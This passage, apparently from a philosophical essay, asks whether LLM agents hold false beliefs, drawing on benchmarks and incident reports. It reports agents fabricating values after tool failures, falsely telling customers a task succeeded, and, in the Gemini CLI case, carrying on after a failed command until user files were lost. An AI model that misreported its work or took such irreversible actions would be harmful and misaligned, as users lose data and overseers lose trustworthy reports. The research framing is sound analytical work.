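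Only the calls that follow the old names count as evidence for premise 2. An agent that starts a fresh search has given up its old representation of the tools, and it may fail because it runs out of actions. The fall in tasks solved combines both kinds of failure. It also includes agents that had never worked out the tools, since several models solved almost nothing even when the names stayed the same.

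The tool names changed places in a cycle, so an agent could have used its old knowledge to find the new arrangement. Suppose the name that used to read files now tests a network connection. The agent can try the name that used to test connections, see what that does now, and continue until it finds the name that now reads files. Toh and colleagues found that agents didn't use this method, and that letting them reason more led to longer searches. An agent can fail to deduce a new arrangement without acting on the old one.

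STT-Arena (2026) tests plans as well as single values. According to Kadu and colleagues, the benchmark introduces an event that can make the agent's plan unworkable, then checks the final state of the environment. It lists acting on an outdated state among the main ways agents fail. But the event depends on the state of the environment and the circumstances, not on what the agent has observed. An agent might therefore fail without ever having seen the condition that changed, which would be ignorance rather than misrepresentation. The benchmark compares changing and unchanging environments only in aggregate, and Kadu and colleagues found no test that paired individual tasks across the two.

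*SyncMind* also defines being out of sync broadly, so that a missed update or a failed task is enough to qualify. Neither is enough to establish misrepresentation, which would require a difference between the agent's state and the world. In the EnvOS runs, for example, Opus 5 at first missed the change in the policy limit, then reread the record and approved the right amount. Gemini ran out of steps in some runs with the current policy available, so it failed without approving anything outdated.

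### Edits the agent knows about and bugs that are gone

In some experiments that seem to show agents acting on outdated information, the change itself could explain the failures. In SWE-Touch, a user edits the code while an agent is working on it, and these edits lower the agent's success rate by 7.7 percentage points on average. The agent is told about the edit and may also be asked to keep it. If the edit makes the task harder or introduces a fault, an agent that respects the user's wishes can fail even with an accurate picture of the code.

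To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could make the same edit silently, with a plain notice, and with a request to preserve it. If agents fail because they are working from the old code, the notice should help and the request should make little further difference. If they fail out of deference, the request should cause most of the failures. The average of 7.7 points can't distinguish these patterns or show whether the agents' faulty code would have worked before the edit.

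A related problem arises in FixedBench, where agents patch bugs that somebody has already fixed. In some runs the agent may falsely believe that the bug is still there, but an agent trained to carry out requests might also see that the code works and supply a patch because the user asked for one. The agent may also never have seen the bug. Any outdated information would then have come from the user's request, which was already false when the agent read it, so it wouldn't be a stale value in the sense used here.

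The agent's other actions could help show whether it takes the bug to be present or is only obeying the request. An agent that takes the bug to be present should try to reproduce it and be ready to stop if it can't. It should also mention the bug if someone else asks whether the program is safe to release. An agent that is only obeying the request has no reason to do either. Without such evidence, neither benchmark adds much to the case for premise 2.

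### Assumptions left over from training

An agent's knowledge can also be out of date before it has read anything. Developers change their software after a model's training ends, and the model keeps writing code for the old version. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), which Xu and colleagues cite, found that models completing code use deprecated functions, which developers advise programmers to stop using. The 2026 experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues with a renamed library, described earlier, measured this kind of failure.

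*Experience Rot* shows how strong such assumptions can be in agents without experience. When the documentation didn't say how the service numbered the months, these agents succeeded in every run if January was 1 but in only 40% if it was 0. When it didn't give the unit for event length, they succeeded in every run if the unit was minutes but in only 17% if it was seconds. These assumptions have the same source as outdated ones and produce equally predictable errors, although they are not exactly outdated, since numbering January as 1 is still the usual convention.

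Errors from a stale value depend on what the agent has read. If an agent acts on an old insurance limit, for example, a different old limit would lead to a different mistake. An assumption from training is the same in every run, whatever the agent has just read, so experimenters can't vary it by changing a page's earlier contents. They have to compare a service that fits the assumption with one that doesn't, as Xu and colleagues did.

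A single relevant experience also overrode the assumption almost completely. Agents that had already used the same version of the service succeeded in at least 99% of runs involving month numbers and event lengths, even with versions on which agents without experience usually failed. The same models could therefore make opposite mistakes about the months, depending on what they had seen earlier in the conversation.

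It is less clear what an assumption from training is about. Sonnet 5's errors followed the old limit of one particular policy, which the agent had looked up. An agent that wrongly enters 1 for January on a service it has never used may represent nothing about that service and only have a general habit of numbering months in the usual way. The agent could still come to represent the service falsely by applying a general assumption to it, but the error alone doesn't show that this has happened.

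## Wrong assumptions about what a tool did

An agent that wrongly assumes one of its actions worked is relying on something that was never true, whereas a stale value was true when the agent read it. Suppose the database agent runs a backup command before the clean-up script. The disk is full, so the command writes nothing, but it ends without an error message. If the agent believes the backup exists, it has a reason to go ahead with a deletion that it might otherwise have put off.

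Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by four things: the action *a*, the response *r* that the agent receives, and the states of the environment before and after the action, *S* and *S*′. They call a tool atomic if the response faithfully reflects the change,

*r* ≡ (*S* → *S*′),

so that every action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. Many real tools don't meet this condition. A command can fail without an error message, and a query can return half the rows it should with nothing to mark the gap. A server can carry out a payment and lose the connection before confirming it, so that the agent receives a timeout although the money has gone. Some databases also go on returning the old record for a short time after saving a new one, and then even an immediate check gives the wrong answer.

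### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and issued the commands to move the files.

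In *Remediation*, a blog post based partly on the transcript, Vanlightly adds that the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files there and declared this stage complete. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the move, and it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

Given the assumption that the new folder existed, each of these steps was sensible. Even the check was reasonable, but it couldn't have exposed the mistake. The old folder would be empty if the files had moved safely and equally empty if the move commands had destroyed them:

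P(empty | moved) = P(empty | destroyed) ≈ 1.

An empty folder therefore did nothing to distinguish success from disaster. Listing the new folder would have done so.

The main sequence of events is better supported than the explanation of how the files disappeared. Gupta argued that when the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command gives the file the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before. He also said that he knew almost nothing about how the command works and had written the analysis with the help of AI. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name. Another pointed out that repeated overwriting should have left one file behind, but the output didn't show one. A third suspected that the agent had created the folder after all and later looked for it in the wrong place, in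 which case its false assumption was about where the folder was. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* calls the transcript a "purported" record.

On the usual account, the move commands alone are modest evidence of a false state, because a fixed script, like the program with the stored variable, would have made the same mistake. The attempt to undo the move is better evidence, because the agent had not planned for that request and used the same assumption for a new purpose, deciding where to look. The agent is also less likely to have copied from a tool result than in the case of stale values, because no tool result had stated that the folder existed. It could still have been following the wording of its own plan.

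After the attempt failed, the agent told Gupta that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". That is a plausible inference from what it had found by then, but it doesn't show what guided its earlier steps.

### Actions that worked but looked failed

The opposite mistake is to assume that an action failed when it took effect. Mansoor and colleagues studied this with two simulated office tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message; in the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulated tools sometimes timed out after carrying out an action, temporarily hid a change, completed only part of an action or reported a conflict. Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, attempted each task 25 times at each of three fault levels.

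Without a safeguard, the agent repeated one-time actions in 20% of customer task runs at the lowest fault level and 72% at the highest. In the invoice task, it did so in 32% and 76% of runs. When software around the tools checked the true state before allowing a second attempt, the rates for both tasks fell to zero at the lowest fault level and 20% at the highest.

In the runs without a safeguard, the instructions told the agent to retry failed calls directly, without checking anything. An agent that follows this instruction will send duplicates whether or not it assumes the first message was sent, so the duplicates don't show that it falsely took the message to be unsent. The improvement in the runs with the safeguard doesn't show that the agent corrected a false assumption either, because the software resolved the unclear cases itself and never showed them to the model.

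Even an agent that chose to retry of its own accord might not have anything wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the first attempt worked, *m* the cost of leaving the message unsent and *d* the cost of sending it twice. If the agent can't check, retrying is the better choice when

(1 − *p*)*m* > *pd*.

An agent may resend a message because it is uncertain whether the first one went out, and that uncertainty is not a misrepresentation. Even if there is an 80% chance that the message went out, resending it makes sense if a missing message would be more than four times as bad as a duplicate. To show that the agent assumed the message was unsent, an experimenter would need a case where resending makes sense only on that assumption, or a second action that depends on it, such as telling a colleague that the customer has heard nothing yet.

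### Incomplete data and unusable replies

Two larger experiments tested what agents report after a tool fails. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, denied permission or a result with missing rows. Each task could still be solved another way. An AI grader compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones in 2,100 runs. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs and failed honestly in 37.1%, for example by reporting that the data were unavailable. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

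In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a single value, such as an account balance. They forced it to call the only tool that could supply the value, and made sure the tool's reply was unusable. Their main results come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 688 questions. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented a value the tool's reply couldn't support, or if it declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as a made-up policy. The share of dishonest responses was 10.17% with a neutral prompt, 14.10% with a prompt typical of commercial use, and 24.67% with the prompt from CrewAI, a popular agent framework, although the last figure comes from a slightly different procedure.

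The table shows how strongly the results depended on the reply. The figures from Sethi and colleagues are for the prompt typical of commercial use.

| What the tool returned | Study | Fabricated or dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | Kaynar and colleagues | 38.3% |
| A refusal of permission | Kaynar and colleagues | 15.3% |
| A timeout error | Kaynar and colleagues | 14.7% |
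| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, marked as successful | Sethi and colleagues | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value, marked as successful | Sethi and colleagues | 23.3% |
| A reply cut off before the value, marked as successful | Sethi and colleagues | 3.5% |
| A server error or timeout, marked as an error | Sethi and colleagues | 0.0% |

Kaynar and colleagues also varied the tool's reply while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal. For DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable of the four models, the rates were 25% and 0%. The content of the reply therefore affects whether an agent fabricates, but in the main experiment the kind of fault accounted for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%.

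### What counts as fabrication

Both studies use "fabrication" to cover more than answers made up from nothing. In an example from Kaynar and colleagues, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned half the rows, and the agent reported their total, 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. The agent added correctly and invented nothing, but it presented the result as the total for all rows, as an agent would if it believed the rows it had were the complete set.

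Sethi and colleagues give the example of a model that receives garbled text in place of an account balance and answers that the balance is $4,182.30. Nobody could predict that figure from what the model had observed. The error in the revenue example, by contrast, is systematic in terms of premise 2, because anyone who has seen the truncated table can predict the exact wrong answer. The revenue error is therefore evidence of a false state, while the invented balance shows only that the model asserted something without support, whether or not it took the figure to be right.

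Sethi and colleagues also count some answers as fabrications when the model only repeats a placeholder. If the tool returns "[REDACTED]" and the model says the balance is "[REDACTED]", the answer falls into the same category as the invented $4,182.30. Such an answer is unhelpful, but it would hardly deceive anyone, and the model could give it without having a false view of the account. The 45.3% rate for redacted values is therefore poor evidence of either false belief or lying. The two kinds of tool output with the highest rates both put something where the value should be, which suggests that many of the answers just repeat it.

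Agents given incomplete data fabricated in 38.3% of runs in one study and 3.5% in the other. In the study with the lower rate, the reply broke off before the balance, so the agent could easily see that the balance was missing. The gap was harder to notice in the other study, because a table with half its rows missing still looks like a table and an agent can still add it up. If agents tended to make up values whenever they lacked them, the missing balance should have led to many fabrications. The low rate suggests that much of the trouble with partial data comes from failing to recognise that it is partial, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks.

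Kaynar and colleagues also tested a prompt instruction to report unavailable data and never state a value that hadn't been obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% when agents were denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% when they received partial data. An agent that is inventing values can follow the instruction by stopping, but one that mistakes half a table for the whole has no reason to think the instruction applies to it.

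Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying failure silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact. As evidence, they report that agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data. But an agent that noticed the problem and ignored it wouldn't repeat the call either, which weakens this evidence. They found better evidence when they stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before acting. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% while correct answers stayed level, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. Written reasoning seems to have given agents a chance to notice that something was wrong, which makes sense if many fabrications are oversights.

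### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and examines it in two existing benchmarks. In the first, agents acted as customer-service staff for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of those failures (about 6% of all runs) the agent claimed success in its closing message. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the second benchmark, which used simulated personal apps and older models, false success made up 67% to 89% of failures.

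An agent's claim of success doesn't show whether it believed the task was done. In the second benchmark, agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. Advani had to exclude two agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. For those designs, recording "success" was only a way to end the run, so it isn't evidence that the agent believed it had succeeded.

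In the designs that remained, the strongest predictors of a false claim were long runs of read-only requests followed by a declaration of success. An agent that never asked an app to change anything can't have misread the app's reply to such a request, so any false belief it had was about its own past actions. Some of these tasks mostly involved reading, so the pattern doesn't prove that the agents skipped the essential step.

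The written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking is more direct evidence of whether its false claims are mistakes or deception. Advani found that before a false claim, the model tended to explain why the action should have worked and then decide to tell the customer that it had, without checking the booking or order. We might expect a model planning to deceive the customer to note the failure first. So the reasoning fits a mistake better, though it may not reflect what produced the message.

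False success was much rarer in the telephone tasks, at 3% of failures compared with 45% for the airline and 48% for the shop. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. The lower rate is consistent with either honest error or deception, because a customer who says that the phone still doesn't work gives a mistaken agent the evidence it lacked and gives a deceptive agent reason to expect that a lie will fail. Advani warns that the telephone tasks may also differ from the rest in other ways.

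### Mistake, deception or no view at all

Sethi and colleagues conclude that an agent reports a failure honestly when the tool signals it. Under the prompt typical of commercial use, none of the 172 responses to a signalled failure was dishonest. This is evidence against the idea that the model generally hides failures, because a model with that tendency would have the most to hide when it knew the tool had failed. The hypothesis that the model is mistaken also needs fewer assumptions than the hypothesis that it lies only when an ambiguous reply gives it an excuse.

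The result doesn't hold for every agent. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, about 15% of runs with a timeout or a denied permission ended in fabrication, even though the agent had received an error. Those tasks took several steps, any wrong value the agent asserted counted as fabrication, and two of the four agents ran on older Llama models. Ordinary errors on the alternative route could therefore explain part of the difference. The drop after the honesty instruction suggests that invented values explain another part.

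Even when deception has been ruled out, an agent's error may not reflect a false belief. A model that answers with a value after receiving an unusable reply may believe the reply contains the answer, or it may have produced the kind of sentence that usually follows a tool call without considering whether the tool worked. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a similar uncertainty about actions. Some agents that were asked to cancel a flight and book the next one cancelled first, then found and reported that there was no suitable replacement. They may have assumed that a replacement was available, or they may have followed the two instructions in order with no view about the second.

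As one remedy, Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 questions improving and one getting worse. If the model had held a settled belief that the tool had supplied the balance, it should have declared success and given the same wrong answer as before. It nearly always declared a failure instead. So in most of these cases the model probably had no settled false belief about the reply and could classify it correctly when prompted. However, the instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty results and redacted placeholders, so it may have given the model a standard it lacked. Asking only whether the tool had returned the balance would remove that doubt.

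The same instruction would be a useful test with the truncated tables used by Kaynar and colleagues. An agent that believes half the rows are all of them should declare that retrieval succeeded and then give the wrong total, while an agent that had not thought about it might notice that the rows stop too soon. The experimenter could then set a second task that depends on the same assumption, such as deleting the original table now that the agent supposedly has a full copy. Asking the agent to confirm that the copy is complete would spoil the test by raising the question. The experimenter would instead check whether the agent deletes the original without such a prompt, and whether it holds back when the tool's output includes a notice that rows are missing.

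## Whether the agent can find and correct its own error

Premise 3 is that agents correct their errors when they see evidence against them. But not everything called a "correction" supports this premise. Suppose the database agent runs the clean-up script on the production database, and a colleague restores the customer records from a backup. This repairs the damage, but the agent may still think the file names the test database. The safeguard against duplicate messages was also a repair of this kind.

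The colleague might instead tell the agent that the file now names production. If the agent then holds back the script, it has corrected its error in response to evidence, as happened when the EnvOS review page displayed the current insurance policy. But the agent was given the right answer and only had to accept or copy it.

An agent can also notice that a result differs from what it expected. For example, it might expect the script to delete about 200 leftover records, but the script reports deleting 48,000. Nobody has mentioned the file, so the agent has to notice the mismatch itself and work out which of its assumptions was wrong.

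Finally, an agent can check without being prompted, by rereading the file before it runs the script. This prevents errors more than it corrects them, and a programmer can build the same check into a simple program. It would be better evidence if the agent checked only when a change was likely or a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Error that the system itself can detect

Some philosophers, including Bickhard in *Interaction and Representation*, argue that a state is a representation only if it can be wrong in a way the system itself can detect. Bickhard objects that on the theories of Fodor, Dretske and Millikan, only an outside observer could tell that a state was false. A frog that mistakes a pebble for a fly can't discover the error by comparing the pebble with the evolutionary history of its fly-detecting cells, because it knows nothing about that history. He adds that error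 can't guide a system's behaviour or learning unless the system can detect it.

On his own account, a system that can act in several ways needs some internal indication of which interactions are available and which internal state each would lead to. Whether an interaction leads to that state depends on the environment, so the indication presupposes something about the environment without describing it. If the system ends up in a different state, at least one presupposition was false. The system can register the failure because the expected and actual states are both internal to it.

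The agent loop allows this kind of detection because each command's result returns to the context that contains the agent's plan. But a failed interaction shows only that something was wrong. The 48,000 deletions might mean that the script connected to production, or that the test database held far more leftovers than the agent thought. If the script prints only "done", the agent has no evidence of the error. An experimenter testing whether an agent can find its own error therefore has to make sure that the evidence reaches the agent.

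Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that detecting a discrepancy isn't enough for a system to find its own error. Their example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. It responds when the engine runs too fast but can't check whether its own measurement is accurate. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators and respond when they disagreed. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* calls this coherence checking and describes it as purely computational, so a system can do it without first knowing what its states mean. An agent that retries every command that returns an error resembles the governor. But an agent compares two sources when it stops because a script's log refers to the production database and the file it read referred to the test database.

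Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that an agent sometimes seems irrational unless we attribute false content to it. A student called Alice waits for a bus to the university that the company cancelled the day before. If she is rational and represents her situation well enough, she will choose a way to get there that is likely to work. Waiting at that stop is unlikely to work, so if she is rational, she doesn't represent her situation well enough.

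The argument is valid, but it needs two additions to support premise 4. The first is evidence that the agent is rational. Correction can provide this, because an agent that acts sensibly once it learns what the file contains was evidently able to choose suitable means. The second is a way to rule out ignorance, since an agent with no information also fails to represent the situation well enough. Correction can't rule out ignorance, because an ignorant agent would also improve on learning the truth. The form of the original error has to do so, as it did when Sonnet 5's wrong payments matched the old policy limits.

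Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that many neural networks stop changing once training ends, and so detect no discrepancies in use. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, imagine a network that judges people's ages from photographs by their wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles are there. Someone who takes a rope for a snake, by contrast, assumes it could move and bite, and can find out that it can't. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent works, but the agent can make many passes through the network, and each tool result can conflict with something it has already read or written.

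According to Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, language models can detect their own errors and sometimes correct them without external feedback. They explain that this is puzzling because, if a model's confidence came from the same signal that generated its answer, confidence would always be highest for the answer it chose and could never reveal a mistake. They therefore consider theories in which a second, partly independent signal evaluates the answer. Such a signal could catch a slip, such as typing "staging" for "test", but not a change in the environment that the agent hasn't seen, because the context contains no evidence of it.

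### The reply from visual illusions

*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, calls the demand for error detection unmotivated and too strong. Its counterexamples are the representations that researchers propose to explain visual illusions. A straight stick half under water, for instance, looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. A natural explanation is that the visual system represents the stick as bent. That representation is false, and the visual system never detects the error, so a theory that requires detection would have to deny that the representation exists.

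Defenders could reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who can find out that the stick is straight by touching it. But on that view, an animal that saw the same bend and had no other way to examine the stick would represent nothing, even though the explanation of what it saw would be the same. The illusions seem to be a good reason not to require error detection for all representation.

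Premise 3 doesn't need that condition. Under that premise, correcting an error is evidence that false content guided the agent. The agent could still have other false content that no evidence can shift. Bielecka and Miłkowski distinguish illusions from the mistakes that interest them, which are easy to recover from once the agent corrects the misrepresentation. Allen's test for concepts in animals likewise uses error detection as evidence rather than as a definition.

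### Content as what the system would revise towards

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, uses error correction to determine what a state represents. On his theory, a state's content is the property in the environment that error-correcting learning would probably lead the state to track better, if the system revised the state at all. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but Buckner says that she was wrong and that her concept already meant *cat* rather than covering both animals, because a child who learns of such a mistake will probably come to separate the two.

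A system can correct its errors without knowing in advance where its learning will lead. For example, someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers, finds that it doesn't, and gives more weight to quacking in future. Revisions that reduce such surprises tend to last. Buckner insists that the system must compute these errors itself, because if an outside source told it whether it was right, the theory would depend on that source for the very thing it is meant to explain. In his view, a frog that never stops snapping at pellets has at most a simpler kind of content.

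This suggests a new way to decide whether the database agent's state means that the file names the test database now, or only that it did when the agent last read it. Suppose after several surprises, the agent starts rereading files before risky steps and watching for signs that a colleague has edited them. These changes make its states track the current contents better, so on Buckner's theory the states were about the current contents all along. If the agent instead got better at recalling exactly what it had read, the second interpretation would fit better.

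Buckner's theory concerns lasting changes in what triggers a type of state. If the agent rereads the file and replaces "test" with "production", it changes its view of one file, which wouldn't settle whether it can correct its own error in Buckner's sense. An agent with fixed weights can make lasting changes only through what it keeps in its context or notes. Training may not count as self-correction either, since a program that checks the database and issues a reward looks like one of the outside sources that Buckner excludes.

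### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when contrary evidence does reach an agent. Much of the work used ALFWorld, a household described in text, where a typical task is to put a clean apple in the fridge. An agent could be told that a knife was on the countertop, then write that it still needed to find a knife and go looking for one. Agents ignored what they had been told in this way in most of the unsuccessful runs, both when they worked from a prompt alone and when they had further training.

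To measure what the agents took to be so, Wang and colleagues added a yes/no question to the end of the history, such as whether the key was in the box. They then read off the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. (This isn't a probe in the sense used earlier, because it involves no trained classifier.) Let *s* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Some questions invite one answer whatever has happened, so they also asked each question without any history and called the resulting difference *b*. The belief value is

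*A* = *y*(*s* − *b*),

where *y* is +1 if the true answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A positive value counts as a correct belief and a negative value as a false one. If there is a knife on the countertop and "no" leads by 3 with the history and by 1 without it, then *A* = (−3) − (−1) = −2.

Because of the subtraction, *A* strictly measures which way the history pushes the answer. If the true answer is "yes", and "yes" leads by 2 without the history and by 1 with it, *A* is −1 and the case counts as a false belief, even though the model would still answer "yes". In practice, *A* corresponded well to what the agents wrote next. In a check on 100 sampled cases, it indicated "no" in 96% of those where the agent's next thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92% of those where the thought implied "yes".

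Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of neglect from two kinds of agent, one trained to imitate expert examples and the other trained by reinforcement learning. They asked the question about the overlooked fact at three stages: before the agent's action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. Before the action, the belief value was close to zero. After the action, it became strongly negative, as though the agent had formed a definite and false expectation. The result raised the value slightly, but it stayed negative for both kinds of agent. Wang and colleagues call this failure to update "belief inertia".

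The false expectation is more like assuming that a backup command has worked than like holding a stale value. But here, unlike in the Gemini CLI case, the next result contained the evidence against it.

When Wang and colleagues cut the history down to the last two turns, the agents still ignored the observation in 95% of the cases, so an overcrowded context doesn't explain the neglect. The agents also weren't following the most recent text, since that was the observation they ignored. They may have been continuing from their own earlier thoughts. These agents write a thought before each action, and one that has written "I need to find a knife" may write it again. Deleting the earlier thoughts from the history would test this.

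In a further experiment on the same cases, Wang and colleagues followed the observation with a description of the environment's true state. The belief value became positive for both kinds of agent, and they succeeded at the tasks much more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents could reason well enough and that their failure to update their beliefs was the main obstacle.

### Selected cases and added text

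Wang and colleagues chose the 100 cases because the agent's next thought ignored the observation. Since the belief value nearly always agrees with the next thought, it was almost bound to be negative at the third stage. The selection may also explain the strongly negative values at the second stage. If agents usually give up weak expectations after a contrary observation, most cases of neglect will involve strong ones. The results therefore describe cases of neglect, but they don't show how readily agents revise false expectations in general. To measure that, an experimenter would group all cases of false expectation by the strength of the expectation and count how often agents corrected it after the observation.

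The experiment with the true state has a different weakness, because the added description changes the text the agent reads as well as any belief it has. The description repeats the neglected fact in plainer words, puts it last, and may contain other useful facts. A model that only copied from the text would also answer correctly after reading the answer. To control for this, the experimenter could repeat the original observation word for word, or add a description of the same length about irrelevant objects, much as the Sokoban experiment used random values. Even with such controls, the agent would only have accepted the truth from someone else rather than found its own error.

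### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to self-correction. Before each action, the agent estimates what its previous action should have led to, checks the estimate against what it observed, and updates a short written description of the environment, which replaces most of the history. They tested it in ALFWorld and two similar environments, by prompting a large model, DeepSeek V3.2, and by training two small Qwen models.

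| Setting | Average gain in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Scenarios seen in training | 6.8 |
| Unseen scenarios | 9.21 |
| Prompting only | 3.28 |
| Training | 10.37 |

The gains varied widely. DeepSeek, which already reasoned before each action in one of the baselines, improved only from 55.7% to 56.4% success on familiar ALFWorld tasks. One of the Qwen models improved from 13.7% to 45.3% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments.

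Wang and colleagues also tried to rule out simpler reasons for the improvement. Prompting DeepSeek to reflect several times used more text than their method (about 153 tokens versus 138) but solved fewer ALFWorld tasks (46.3% versus 49.8%). More writing alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the difference between the two approaches is only about five tasks if, as the figures suggest, they used the 134 unseen ones. In ScienceWorld, their method also outperformed one that only summarised the history, by 70.9% to 67.1% in familiar scenarios and 70.8% to 64.9% in unfamiliar ones.

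In the neglect cases, the belief value rose at each step of the method, crossed zero around the verification, and rose most after the update. The last rise is weak evidence that the agent's belief changed, because by then the agent had written something like "there is a knife on the coffee table" and could answer the next question by reading that sentence.

Wang and colleagues describe the estimate as a prediction made before the agent processes the new observation, but their formula already includes that observation in the model's input. Their ALFWorld prompt asks the agent what it expected to see and then what it actually saw, but only after the result has arrived, so the agent could invent an expectation to fit it. A simple remedy would be for the agent to write down its expectation when it requests the action, before the result can influence it.

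The method also tells the agent to look for a clash. Its success suggests that these models can often find one when told to, but doesn't show that they would look unprompted. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually recognise a failed retrieval when told to classify it.

### When an error resists the evidence

Resistance to evidence doesn't rule out belief. A man can ignore every sign that his business is failing and still believe that it is doing well. So an agent's error that survives clear evidence doesn't, for that reason alone, count against premise 3 or the argument that depends on it.

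An agent can sometimes reasonably resist evidence that it is wrong. *Predictive coding and representationalism* (Gładziejewski, 2015) describes a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its hypotheses when the predictions fail, giving a failure more weight the more reliable it takes the signal to be. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An agent that is 99% sure there is no knife on the countertop, and receives a report that is 20 times more likely if there is one, should still be about 83% sure that there isn't.

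Agents in ALFWorld have little reason to distrust their observations, since the text is their only source of information about the household and nothing suggests that it is unreliable. An agent that ignores an observation more likely failed to take it in, which is different from resisting it. To separate the two, an experimenter could ask the agent what it had just observed. If it mentioned a knife and still went to search for one, it would be resisting the evidence or failing to connect it to the plan. Wang and colleagues tested a partial version of this, a variant in which the agent had to restate the observation before describing its situation. It did less well than their full method, which suggests that taking in the words isn't always enough.

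Resistance on one occasion is therefore poor evidence either way. It matters more whether resistance varies with the quality of the evidence. In the database example, one group of agents could receive an official log entry recording that the file now names production, and another group could receive an unsigned comment from an unrelated project making the same claim. An agent that follows whatever it read last will change its plan in both cases, and an agent with a fixed routine won't change its plan in either. If the log changes the plan much more often than the comment does, the agent is weighing evidence about the file. If no evidence could correct the error, however clear or often repeated, a habit would be the better explanation. The error might still involve false content, as illusions do, but premise 3 would give no reason to think so.

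### Corrections that spread

A direct correction can fix only a single action. An agent told not to run the clean-up script may comply only because of the instruction. The most informative correction would also change the agent's other plans that depend on the same fact, without anyone spelling out the consequences.

Buckner describes an experiment with ravens that has this form. Ravens hide food differently when another raven is watching. He and two colleagues trained ravens to look through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. Later, the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole for the first time, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They could not see a competitor, but they behaved as they did when a visible one was watching. Nobody had trained them to guard against peepholes. On Buckner's interpretation, they had learned that looking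 through a peephole was a way of seeing, and they applied what they already knew about being seen.

When someone changes their mind about what a thing is, their other expectations about it should change too. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya give the example of someone who takes white grains to be salt. If the grains don't taste salty, the person gives up the hypothesis that they are salt, and so should also stop expecting them to preserve meat.

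Suppose the database agent still has three jobs to do: run the clean-up script, start a load test that floods the database with artificial orders, and write setup instructions for new developers. It has read the code of both programs and knows that each takes the database name from the configuration file. It then receives a log entry showing that the clean-up script's last trial run connected to production. The entry contains nothing about the file, the load test or the instructions. An agent that has revised its view of the file should hold back both the script and the load test, and it should no longer write that the project uses the test database. It should also carry on with work that doesn't depend on the file.

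A capable model might still pass by working out each answer separately from the log, without revising any single state. Varying the order of the jobs and removing the log entry after the first job would make that harder. If the agent still held back the load test, something other than the entry's wording must have preserved the correction, although the experimenter would have to check that the agent hadn't saved the correction in a note. Wang and colleagues asked only about the fact they had corrected and measured success on the same task. The EnvOS experiments displayed the new value just before the step that needed it. In both cases, the agents often corrected their errors when given evidence, but corrections limited to the task at hand would have produced the same results.

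## Whether actions fit the picture found inside the model

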